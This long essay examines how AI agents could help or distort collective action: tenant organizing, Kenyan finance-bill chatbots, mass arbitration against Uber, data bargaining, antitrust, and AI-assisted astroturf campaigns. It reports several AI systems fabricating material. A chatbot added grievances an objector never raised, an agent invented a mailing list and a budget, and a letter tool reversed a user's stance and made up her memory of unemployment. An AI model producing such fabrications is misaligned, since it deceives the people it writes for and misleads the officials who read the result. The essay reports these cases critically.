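AI can also change what people ask for. One objector accidentally sent the council his whole conversation with ChatGPT. After it drafted a letter about his concerns, he asked whether it could add anything else, and it suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact, none of which he had raised. A council that counts such letters could conclude that residents are worried about flooding when the concern came from ChatGPT. An agent that writes for tenants should therefore ask each of them what is wrong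 before offering a list of possible grievances.

Councils are trying several responses. In its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, the Planning Advisory Service directly asks AI systems to write 800 to 1,000 words on a planning application, invent no laws, note that AI helped, and not encourage "automated mass submissions". An agent could easily follow most of these requests, but the last is harder for a group like the tenants, because 10,000 similar complaints could all be true.

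Some councils want to limit the length of submissions or ask residents to explain their problem out loud, according to Peters. Speaking to an official would again take some effort, which would discourage people who don't much care. It would also be hardest on people who struggle with English or official language, who are among those AI helps most.

Councils can also use AI to read consultation responses. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool for planners in Cambridge summarized three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that had taken 18.5 hours by hand. If such tools work well, mass objections will no longer overwhelm a council, but a resident's letter may become one line in a summary.

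### Kenya's finance bill

In June 2024, young Kenyans organizing against a finance bill that would have raised many taxes used AI mainly to read the bill. *This Kenyan-made ChatGPT tool answers your questions about the 2024 Finance Bill* (Musau, 2024) describes Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot built by the developer Kelvin Onkundi. It explained the bill clause by clause and gave out the contact details of members of parliament, according to Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025). When a parliamentary committee published a 300-page report on the bill, Onkundi added it to the chatbot.

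Another developer made Corrupt Politicians GPT, which searched the web and listed the scandals linked to any politician a user named. Citizen Digital's *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education* describes it as one of a wider set of such tools. On June 26, after deadly protests, President William Ruto said he would not sign the bill.

The finance bill chatbot probably helped some people understand a long and technical bill, but it only answered questions. It didn't identify opponents of the bill or send them calls to march. Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government* calls it "the spark that ignited a digital revolution", which is much more than the evidence supports. Nobody can observe how the protests would have gone without the chatbot, and protesters had other ways to inform and organize each other. One live audio discussion on X drew more than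 100,000 people, according to Global Voices' *Young Kenyans use technology to mobilize against finance bill amid disinformation surge* (2024).

A year later, Rose Njeri, a software developer in Nairobi, built a simpler tool called Civic Email, which let people send objections to the 2025 finance bill to officials they chose from a list. Musau (2025), in *What we know about Rose Njeri's arrest*, describes it as essentially an email sender, and it may not have used AI. Police arrested her on May 30 and she spent four days in detention, according to CPJ's *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026). She was charged with unauthorized interference with a computer system. In June a magistrate found the charges too ambiguous to amount to an offense, as Mwakilishi's *Web Developer Rose Njeri Acquitted in Nairobi Over Viral Campaign* (2025) reports.

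Civic Email made it very easy to object, with little risk to each sender but a large risk to Njeri, who built it. An AI agent that organizes tenants would also have an owner, and a landlord who can't sue thousands of letter writers may be able to sue the person or association that owns the agent.

### Agents that try to bring people together

The petition tool, the complaint drafts and the Kenyan chatbots were all used by people who had already decided to do something. Running a campaign also means finding people who haven't and getting them to turn up. Election texting bots do a small part of this, though the figures on response rates come from a company that sells the bots. The AI Village has tested much more of this work, and its logs show how much the agents relied on people.

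Before their first event, in June 2025, the agents spent weeks looking for a venue, using a budget one of them had invented. According to AI Digest, they negotiated with one venue until they learned it cost $7,500. A staff member eventually told them to pick a public park and focus on getting people to come. The agents then made several sign-up forms that the public couldn't open, and AI Digest reports that human visitors had to teach them to paste a link instead of typing it from memory. Two days before the event, they thought nobody had confirmed, until one of them checked the form and found eight names.

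The park cleanup in February 2026 shows that the agents' writing could attract people. One volunteer said the agents' article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. But San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the cleanup there and concentrated on the Bronx. The first documented cleanup was in Philadelphia, where the outsider who had been promoting the project cleaned a park on her own initiative and sent the agents photographs, AI Digest reports.

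By June 2026 the agents were much better at planning. They chose between two venues that a human organizer offered and tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. AI Digest reports that sign-ups reached 37 after it sent its own newsletter, so at least some recruiting relied on an audience that people had already built. On the night of the event, one agent took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue and another stalled twice.

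Fifteen people came, compared with 23 a year earlier. The two events were too different to show that agents have become worse at drawing a crowd, but they do show that much better planning didn't automatically produce a bigger one. Both events offered an evening with AI agents, which mostly appeals to people curious about AI. A tenant who is owed $200 has a stronger reason to come to a meeting, but she may also fear that her landlord will hear about it.

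For tenants, the evidence so far consists of a few successes, such as the London man who used AI to argue his rent down and the New York tenants whose association began with a property database. People are more likely to report successes than failures, and neither case shows what would have happened without the software. A tenant union with 200 buildings could learn more by giving an agent to 100 of them, chosen at random, and spending the same amount on human organizers in the rest. It should then count how many people in each group attend meetings and how many return, because sign-ups alone would make the agent look better than it is.

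## When organized numbers become bargaining power

Even if an agent fills every tenants' meeting, the landlord has no reason to refund anyone. He will pay only if refusing would cost him more, so the tenants need something he wants that they can withhold. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" for organized strength that lets the weaker side of a relationship bargain with the stronger.

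### Galbraith's theory and its critics

Economists had long expected competition to protect people from powerful companies, since a mill that overcharged would lose customers to another. Galbraith argued in 1952 that this no longer worked well in industries with a few giant firms. In a chapter of *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he argues that the main restraint on such firms comes from the people and companies they buy from and sell to.

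Galbraith's clearest case was steel. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked 72 hours a week, with a 24-hour shift every two weeks. A customer who thought a mill charged too much could buy elsewhere, but a worker usually could not move and needed a job. He thought the companies' power itself created the steelworkers' union, because it gave workers a reason to organize and large profits to claim a share of. Large retailers played a similar role for shoppers. A grocery chain could make its own goods, offer all its business to one supplier for a lower price, or leave suppliers unsure of its next order. In Scandinavia, consumer-owned cooperatives did the same.

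Many critics rejected Galbraith's claim that countervailing power arises by itself. Chirat (2021), in *When Berle and Galbraith brought political economy back to life*, reports that even Adolf Berle, a lawyer who admired the book, called this part the "least satisfactory". Galbraith's own example of small American builders counts against the claim. Thousands of them paid powerful suppliers high prices for materials, so they had every reason to organize, yet they remained weak. Olson's argument about large groups explains why a shared reason isn't enough. Steelworkers also faced a powerful industry for decades before they won. A national strike failed in 1919, and U.S. Steel recognized the union only in 1937, two years after a federal law protected organizing. Galbraith later admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

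It is also unclear who benefits when a second powerful group appears. Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008) describes models in which stronger retailers get lower prices from suppliers but shoppers pay more. Alexander's *Countervailing Power* (2020), written for the American Antitrust Institute, cites studies of American health insurers that paid hospitals less as they grew, while patients' premiums rose. She argues that two powerful sides will usually find it profitable to keep prices high and split the proceeds. The landlord could similarly pay for the tenants' refunds by charging new tenants more.

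Alexander grants that consumers could benefit if they bargained together, but says they almost never do. AI agents might change that, since much of the difficulty is in organizing so many people.

### What law can supply

Governments could help people build countervailing power if it doesn't arise by itself. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), Andrias and Sachs ask how law can make it easier for poor and working-class Americans to organize, including as tenants, debtors and welfare recipients. They focus mainly on political power, and cite the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that when rich and poor Americans disagree, policy bears no relation to how many poor people support it. Researchers have found an exception where citizens belong to large, politically active membership organizations.

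One model is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected union organizing. The Forge, a publication for organizers, adds the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which required banks to serve local communities and so gave local groups something specific to demand from them. Both laws made it easier for people to build their own power, though they didn't transfer power directly.

LPE Project's *Law and Countervailing Tenant Power in the Real Estate State* summarizes what Andrias and Sachs think such laws must do. The laws should grant rights to groups, which encourages people to see their problem as shared, and give those groups money and information. They should also give members ways to win real improvements in their lives and protect them when they protest or strike.

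An agent can supply much of the information and some of the labor, but it can't stop a landlord from evicting the tenant who organized a meeting. *Tenant Union Law* draws on ten campaigns and finds that tenant unions have won concessions both with and without a law on collective bargaining. It still describes two legal protections as necessary: organizers' access to buildings and tenants' right to meet in the common areas. Without these protections, tenants may be afraid to meet, and a better agent may mostly show them how many others share that fear.

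### What a group can withhold

An official may read a petition with 10,000 signatures as a warning about votes, but the signers aren't withholding anything. Numbers matter more when members can all withhold something at once. A landlord who loses one tenant can probably find another at the same rent, but if 3,000 leave, he may have to cut the rent to fill their apartments. Snyder describes models in which large buyers have bargaining power for the same reason, because a seller who loses a big customer has to offer the goods to others at falling prices.

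| What members withhold | What the target loses | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Labor** | Production | Replacement workers or machines |
| **Rent** | Income | Quick evictions and a long line of new tenants |
| **Purchases** | Sales | No other seller to buy from |
| **Data** | Material for training AI | Copies it already has, or similar data from others |
| **Votes** | Public office | Members who would never switch sides |
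| **A waiver of legal claims** | Certainty that members won't sue | Weak claims or missed deadlines |

Studies of wholesale drugs and hospital services show how much alternatives matter. Snyder reports that large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. So 3,000 tenants might bargain for cheaper internet service if two companies served their buildings. If only one did, they would have to threaten to go without internet.

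Galbraith also saw that buyers lose their power when demand is strong, because sellers can easily replace them. In a housing shortage, a landlord could quickly fill the apartments of evicted strikers, so the strength of a rent strike depends on how long the evictions take. An agent could use public listings to tell tenants when their landlord is having trouble filling apartments, but it can't change the number of vacancies in the city.

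### How thousands of small claims cost Uber millions

The last item in the table, a waiver of legal claims, has already given large groups of strangers power over companies. Many American companies' terms of service forbid class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. They require each person to use arbitration instead, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. Few people would go through a hearing alone over $200, so the terms protected companies from many small claims.

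But companies often agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees, partly so that courts would accept the terms as fair. Lawyers turned that promise against them through mass arbitration:

1. **Recruit.** A law firm advertises online for people with the same complaint and signs up thousands of them for a share of whatever they win.
2. **File.** It submits a separate but almost identical claim for each person.
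3. **Bill.** The organization that runs the arbitrations charges the company for every case, before anyone has heard evidence.
4. **Settle or fight.** The company pays the fees, asks a court to stop the cases, or pays people to give up their claims.

In 2018, 12,501 Uber drivers filed claims that the company had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. The filing fees alone, at $1,500 each, came to almost $19 million. That December, the drivers told a court that Uber had paid the fees in only 296 cases. The following year, Uber told investors that it had reached agreements with a large majority of the more than 60,000 drivers who had filed claims or planned to. It expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million, including lawyers' fees.

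A second case shows that the pressure doesn't depend on how good the claims are. In 2020, Uber's food delivery service stopped charging delivery fees on orders from some Black-owned restaurants. About 31,000 customers, all represented by one law firm, filed claims that this was racial discrimination. The American Arbitration Association billed Uber $1,400 each for the first 7,771 cases, or about $10.9 million, and the fees for all 31,000 could have passed $90 million. Uber sued to block the bills. In 2022 a New York appeals court refused, noting that the fees followed from Uber's own choice to forbid group claims.

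If the tenants' leases had similar terms, 10,000 claims with fees of $1,500 each would cost their landlord $15 million. He could refund seven years of overcharges for less. But he would owe the same fees if he had never overcharged anyone, so a law firm could also pressure an honest landlord by using an agent to recruit clients and draft claims at almost no cost.

Companies and arbitrators have since made the tactic harder. Some companies rewrote their terms so that arbitrators hear similar cases in small batches, which can leave most people waiting for years. In 2024 the American Arbitration Association replaced the first fee for each case with a single starting fee for the whole group. The same year, a federal appeals court refused to make Samsung pay fees for tens of thousands of claims, because the claimants hadn't proved they had arbitration agreements with the company. An agent that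 collects names and drafts claims would no longer give a law firm much leverage unless it also collected each person's receipts or account records.

Amazon instead dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 and let people sue in court, after customers filed about 75,000 claims over recordings made by its Alexa devices. Class actions help scattered groups because one case can cover people who never signed up. Whether a group uses arbitration or a class action, it still has to divide any settlement among members with different losses.

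### Bargaining over the data that AI needs

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people whose work goes into AI systems bargain as groups with the companies that build them. These people include journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users whose data companies collect. Information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have kept people producing it anyway. The paper argues that AI undermines this arrangement by making it much easier to extract what is valuable in published work, and that the companies with the most capital will gain most.

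A reporter who bargains alone has little bargaining power. Suppose an AI company values the work of 100,000 reporters at $50 million a year, but losing any one of them would cost it only $10, because others cover most of the same events. Bargaining separately, each reporter could demand at most $10, or $1 million in total. If they all refused to supply their work unless the company paid the whole group, they could demand up to $50 million, or $500 each.

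To do this, the reporters would first give an organization they trust the right to negotiate over their work. They would then have to stop AI companies from getting the same articles for free, for instance by blocking the programs that copy websites. Researchers would estimate how much the articles improve a model so that the reporters could recognize a fair offer. The organization would then negotiate the payment, how the company may use the articles, and what it must report back.

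Nobody has tested the whole plan, and the hardest part looks to be keeping the articles from AI companies. These companies already have copies of much published text, so the reporters could withhold only what they write next. If 20,000 reporters stayed outside the group and covered the same events, the company might not need the other 80,000. An agent could help by finding copies of members' articles on other sites and asking for their removal, but it couldn't remove the facts from other reporters' coverage.

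Large publishers have less need to bargain as a group. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. One of them, between OpenAI and News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. News Corp owns *The Wall Street Journal* and other papers, so its archive, unlike a freelance writer's, is large enough to be worth paying for by itself.

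The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate as a group with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. But it says such a law shouldn't specify when AI companies need a license. The administration believes training on copyrighted work is legal but wants to leave the question to the courts. If the courts agree, a company could refuse to bargain and still train on any published article it can lawfully get. The reporters would be free to negotiate as a group but would have little to withhold except work behind a paywall.

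### Who gains when both sides have agents

Cheaper organizing helps a large group far more than a small one. Suppose ten firms overcharge a million consumers by $5 each, or $5 million in total. If it costs $10 to reach and sign up each consumer, organizing all of them costs $10 million, twice what they could win. If agents cut that cost by 99%, to $100,000, the consumers could come out $4.9 million ahead.

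The ten firms could always afford to organize. Each has $500,000 at stake, and even at $1,000 per firm, a joint defense would cost only $10,000 in total to arrange. The same 99% fall in costs saves the firms $9,900 and the consumers $9.9 million.

Somebody still has to put up the $100,000. A lawyer who did so for 20% of the winnings would collect $1 million if every consumer signed up. If only 5% did, the low end of the reply rate an election texting company reported, she would collect $50,000 and lose half her money. She needs 10% to break even, so the response rate now matters more than the cost of each message.

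The firms will also use agents once the fight begins. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total work on the case. If the consumers' side puts in 1,000 hours and the firms put in 9,000, the consumers have a 10% chance. If agents make both sides 100 times as productive, the consumers' chance is still 10%. If the firms' agents are also twice as good as the consumers', that chance falls to about 5%. So agents may let consumers start many fights that they couldn't afford before without making them more likely to win any one of them.

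*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) explains why the firms' agents might well be better. What people gain from agents depends on whether they have one, how good it is and how many they can run. Vendors are likely to offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for better planning and more tools, and large teams of agents may cost more than an individual or small organization can pay. In negotiation experiments the paper cites, stronger agents acting for sellers consistently outnegotiated weaker ones acting for buyers.

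Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could reduce inequality. Beyond a certain point, a better agent may add little to many tasks, and as prices fall, most people could afford one that is good enough. They suggest studying "universal basic agency", a guarantee that every citizen gets some help from an AI agent, perhaps one with a legal duty to act only in that citizen's interest.

Organizing partly solves the problem of unequal agents. If 10,000 tenants pay $5 each, they have $50,000 to spend on one very good agent, which few of them could afford alone. The landlord may still be able to spend more, but unequal agents are a bigger problem for people who bargain separately, such as a tenant negotiating her lease renewal with the landlord's software.

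Who owns an agent may matter as much as how well it works. Shahidi and colleagues expect the effects of agents to depend on whether they work within one company's platform or across several. Sharp and colleagues warn that companies controlling the data and software an agent needs can act as gatekeepers. A driver shouldn't expect an assistant built into a ride-hailing app to recruit other drivers for a strike. An independent agent might do so, but the company could block it from connecting to the app. Groups that plan to bargain with a company should therefore keep their member lists somewhere the company doesn't control.

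Both sides could end up worse off even if their agents are equally good. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people often do better in bargaining if they send someone who is less desperate for a deal. It is hard to find a human negotiator with the right amount of stubbornness, but people may be able to choose how stubborn their AI agent is. If the landlord and the tenants both choose very stubborn agents, they could end up in court even when there was a deal both would have accepted.

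### When bargaining together is illegal

In the United States, independent sellers who agree on a price are usually guilty of price fixing, even if the buyer is much stronger than they are. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. The city did, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had broken antitrust law. Alexander reports that courts have generally rejected countervailing power as a defense. After Apple joined book publishers in a plan that raised e-book prices, it tried a version of this defense, citing Amazon's strength, and lost.

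Unions and farm cooperatives have exemptions from antitrust law. Alexander describes these as a decision to put the living standards of workers and farm families ahead of competition in their markets. Uber drivers may not qualify for the union exemption if the law treats each of them as an independent business. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a Seattle law allowing drivers to bargain together over pay was not immune from antitrust law, partly because the state didn't supervise the bargaining. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2024 that lets drivers unionize under state supervision. Without such a law, thousands of drivers can file claims against Uber on the same day, but they may violate antitrust law if they agree on a minimum fare.

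Tenants are buyers of housing, and a rent strike is more likely to get them evicted than charged with price fixing. Reporters who sell their work together face a greater antitrust risk. Vincent and colleagues want antitrust agencies to state that groups like the reporters' are legal, or to create an exemption. Alexander opposes new exemptions for intermediaries such as news organizations, because she expects them to keep the gains. Both could be right about different groups. An organization that passes most of its income to the writers looks more like a union. A group of publishers that keeps the money is closer to the intermediaries Alexander is worried about. An exemption could require the group to publish how much its members receive.

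Sellers who want to form a cartel, a group that secretly keeps prices high, could use the same tools as the tenants. Cartels often break down because members cheat by cutting their prices. An agent could match the members' pledges, watch every price and report anyone who cheats. Ten landlords could form a cartel without agents, but agents would help them hold it together.

Software may even keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which separate pricing programs learned to set prices above competitive levels, and they cite evidence of a similar effect at German gas stations after 2017. One explanation is that the programs tried too few alternatives to find that undercutting a rival was profitable, and making them try more lowered prices. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that it used private data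 from competing landlords to recommend rents. RealPage denied breaking the law, and in 2025 it agreed to limit the data it uses.

Companies that sell AI agents could forbid them to help competitors set prices together, but the agents would then have to distinguish cartels from farm cooperatives. Both are groups of independent sellers who want a better price, so they may make nearly the same request. Before helping, an agent would have to find out who the members are, what they sell and which exemption covers them. Members of a cartel could lie about all three, so the agent should also refuse to keep the arrangement secret, since a cartel would risk prosecution if it bargained openly, as a farm cooperative can.

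## How fake grassroots campaigns are made

The tenants' bargaining power comes from the rent they can withhold. By contrast, a landlord who wants the city council to reject a rent cap needs the council to believe that many tenants oppose it, and he can try to create that belief without changing any tenant's mind.

He would probably use a mass comment campaign, which is an organized effort to send an agency many messages on one proposal. There is nothing dishonest about that in itself, and unions, churches and environmental groups do it often. The dishonest versions differ in what is false:

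| Type | What the landlord does | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented people** | Signs letters with made-up names | The tenant doesn't exist |
| **Borrowed names** | Signs letters with real tenants' names without asking | The tenant never agreed |
| **Steered supporters** | Texts tenants that the cap will close their building, then drafts a letter for anyone who believes it | The tenant agreed, but to a one-sided or misleading story |
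| **Hidden sponsor** | Secretly pays for a "tenants' group" whose members really do oppose the cap | The tenant is sincere, but the group isn't independent |

A single campaign can do several of these things. Hardly anyone defends inventing people or using real people's names without permission, but many defend steering supporters and keeping sponsors private, because ordinary lobbying often involves some of both.

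### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (announcement reposted by 100percentbronx, 2021).

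The broadband industry funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the industry spent $4.2 million on it, or just under 50 cents per fake comment. The campaign also sent half a million letters to Congress. It was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

The nonprofit Broadband for America ran the campaign and hired six lead generators, companies that collect the names of possible customers for advertisers. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the six were supposed to steer people into submitting real comments by offering prizes such as gift cards, but instead they put real people's names on comments those people had never seen. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* adds that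 1.4 million of the names came from a data breach and that the campaign went ahead despite warning signs.

If a sponsor pays for comments by the thousand, a contractor earns more by making them up than by persuading people to write them. An AI agent told to collect 10,000 letters could also fabricate them, even if nobody intended fraud. The AI Village agent that invented a 93-person mailing list, for example, was only trying to publicize an event.

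The other side had even more fake comments. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favor of keeping the rules, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators couldn't find. According to the attorney general's report, quoted in HuffPost, the broadband campaign used real people's names, while software generated the names and addresses on these comments. Without the fakes, a little over 4 million comments remain, far fewer than the student submitted.

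James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. According to Law&Crime, the office also did not find that they or their lobbyists had broken New York law, but wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns". Broadband for America did not respond to BuzzFeed News. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and did not reply to The Philadelphia Inquirer for *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Three more firms paid $615,000 in 2023, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The contractors paid about $5 million in all, and the companies that funded the campaign paid no penalty.

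Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns aimed at agencies and officials. Techdirt describes similar fakes in federal proceedings on retirement advice and payday loans. All of this happened before ChatGPT existed, so fraud on this scale does not require AI.

### Letters about clean air and energy

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area, voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers a fee, starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a water heater, and would eventually have affected about 10 million appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

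An item on the board's agenda normally gets a handful of comments at most. This one got tens of thousands of emails, more than 20,000 of them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, overstates the evidence, because the article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters, but the company didn't answer the newspaper's questions. AI may have written every letter, reworded a template or done very little.

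It is also unclear how many of the letters were genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, it got about one message for every 25 people contacted, which is believable for an honest campaign. But some names were probably used without permission, since three of the five people who responded when the district checked knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

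Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a statement that the district had done a poor job of telling millions of people what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had informed them and made it easy to write to the board. He added that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. He didn't say who had paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules, but this doesn't show that the gas company paid for the letters.

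People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to take it to court, and an appeals court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have decided the result without being the main reason for it.

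The Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that state lawmakers later asked for an investigation. State Senator Ben Allen wanted to know who was behind the comments and whose interests they served.

A much smaller case occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area. An industry group called the Common Sense Coalition used a platform named Speak4 to email members of the regional air board, asking for studies of the economic effects of its rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them, about 12%, carried the names of people who had not agreed to send them. One man called the letter bearing his name "forged". It is unclear whether the other 75 emails were genuine.

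CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* is a press release from the campaign's opponents. It includes no response from the coalition, Speak4 or the Bay Area Council, a business group that backs the coalition and whose members include Chevron. The opponents also say that the air district already studies the economic effects of its rules, as the law requires. Residents who did agree to the letters may not have known this.

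Ohio officials who decide on energy projects have received comments in the names of people who never authorized them or who don't seem to exist. The comments oppose renewable energy and promote fossil fuels. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that regulators have done little about them, but it doesn't say how many there were or identify a sponsor.

These are probably not isolated cases. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and environmental rules have drawn large numbers of comments, often written with automation or AI. But a large number of AI-written comments doesn't prove fraud, since many people with real concerns now use AI to write. The best evidence in the California cases is that some of the people named on the letters, when asked, said they had never heard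 of them.

### Real people, with help for one side only

In the summer of 2026, Neighbors for Strong Communities, a nonprofit incorporated that June, asked residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, to support Flock Safety, a company whose roadside cameras record license plates for the police. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes how one of the nonprofit's texts reached Ashley Smith, a mother of four who had never heard of the group. The text offered AI help with writing to officials, but she noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote her own email instead, warning officials about the campaign.

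An offer like this can mislead officials even if every letter is sincere. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 tenants favor a rent cap and 3,000 oppose it. The landlord texts all of them but drafts letters only for the opponents. If 10% of the opponents send one and 1% of the supporters write their own, the council gets 300 letters against the cap and 70 in favor. About 81% of the letters are then against a cap that 70% of the tenants favor.

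The text to Smith revealed little about who was behind the campaign. The group's website described a partnership in which Flock contributed its experience with public safety technology and the group "independently designed and managed" the campaign. Neither Flock nor the group answered Sledge's questions.

The campaign failed when the Knox County commissioners voted unanimously on August 31, 2026, to remove the cameras. Sieber (2026), in *Knox County joins cities nationwide in removing Flock cameras*, reports that about 100 people packed the meeting room with signs opposing the cameras. Other American cities had already canceled their contracts with Flock, so the commissioners had plenty of reasons to vote for removal, whatever they thought of the texts.

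The same group campaigned in California for Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other states had sued to block the merger. The group texted Californians that Paramount might leave the state and asked them to press Bonta to change his mind (Sledge, 2026, *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger*).

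Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposed the merger, tried the group's letter-writing tool and described the result in *I Typed “Block the Merger.” AI Revised it to “Drop Your Opposition.”* (Antell, 2026). She typed one sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the deal, and the tool returned a letter in her name urging him to drop his opposition. The letter also described how terrible she had felt when she couldn't find steady work, something she had never mentioned. She could review the letter before sending it, but someone who didn't read it carefully might have sent Bonta the opposite of what they believed.

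The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company whose software writes the letters. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) quotes an email in which he admitted that Antell had found "something that should not have happened". He said the group had since strengthened its safeguards against invented personal details. He also said thousands of real Californians had taken part, and that Antell had knowingly sent a contrary answer to an advocacy campaign to see what would happen. By the time she wrote about his reply, the online form had closed. One test can't show how many other letters were wrong, and she asked the group to check them.

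Kelly would not name the campaign's donors but told Sledge that it was independent of Paramount. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the texts, and Paramount did not respond. It is therefore still unknown whether a company with a stake in the merger was a hidden sponsor.

On September 21, the 12 states settled their lawsuit, which cleared the way for the merger. There is no evidence that the letters played a part. In *Attorneys General Cave to Paramount’s Extortion Threats*, González (2026), who had opposed the deal, blames pressure from the company. Paramount's chief executive had reportedly threatened to move the studio out of California, and the company had asked a judge to make its opponents post a $1.88 billion bond, either of which would have worried Bonta more than the emails.

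### Where astroturf meets ordinary lobbying

For decades, companies have hired consultants to organize public support. The sociologist Edward Walker studied this trade in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), using interviews, surveys and public records. He found that about 40% of the 500 largest American companies appeared on the client lists of consultants who sell such campaigns. The consultants find people who are likely to agree with the client, then make it easy for them to write or call. Some advocacy groups also hire consultants to do organizing that members might once have done.

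In Walker's account, most of this work consists of making it easier for real people to participate. A tenants' agent does the same when it drafts a complaint for someone who would not otherwise have found the time. The two differ mainly in whom the organizer asks. A consultant whom a landlord pays to find opponents of a rent cap will not contact its supporters, so the council hears from people selected because they agree with the landlord.

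A campaign against the Knoxville cameras shows how hard it is to distinguish fake grassroots campaigns from ordinary advocacy. *Tell Knox County Commissioners*, a page run by Americans for Prosperity, a large conservative advocacy group with wealthy donors, let visitors send officials a letter opposing Flock with a few clicks. It offered no letter in favor of the cameras. It also claimed that Flock stores drivers' data indefinitely, although Flock's standard practice is to delete it after 30 days. The page was one-sided and arguably misleading, like many appeals from groups of every political leaning.

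But anyone who opened the page could see who was asking and what the letter would say. Neighbors for Strong Communities used a local-sounding name and asked people for their views, as a survey would, before offering help to one side. That is worse than an openly one-sided appeal because it misleads people about what they are taking part in. People who disagree with a petition can close the page, but survey respondents expect their answers to count whichever side they take.

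There is a reasonable case for letting sponsors stay private. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights group NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost their jobs. Tenants who give $20 to a strike fund have a similar reason to hide their names from the landlord. One can also argue that when a sincere opponent of the rent cap signs a letter, her opinion counts just as much no matter who paid to mail it.

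Her opinion should count, but the council may be drawing a second conclusion from her letter. If it believes that tenants organized themselves, it will think they care enough to keep going after the vote. A campaign that stops when the landlord's money runs out doesn't show that commitment. To tell the difference, the council needs to know who directs the campaign and whether any one company pays for most of it. Disclosing this would reveal the landlord's role without naming tenants who gave $20.

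Secrecy is also risky for the sponsor. Walker found that deceptive campaigns often don't work. In Knoxville, the group's text turned at least one resident into an active opponent. A company with real supporters may do better by naming itself and asking them to speak up, though one with very few may feel it has nothing to lose by hiding its role.

### What AI makes easier

The 2017 campaigns already had millions of messages, so the largest change from AI may be in how much the messages differ from one another. Having people write each of the broadband campaign's 8.5 million comments from scratch, at five minutes apiece, would have taken more than 700,000 hours and cost over $10 million at $15 an hour. If an AI model writes each one for a tenth of a cent, the total is $8,500. Officials could once spot a form letter by its repeated sentences, but checking for repetition will catch fewer and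 fewer campaigns.

AI can also supply the personal details that make a letter convincing. In the letter in Antell's name, for example, a made-up memory of unemployment would have been hard to recognize as false, because it was plausible and only she could have contradicted it.

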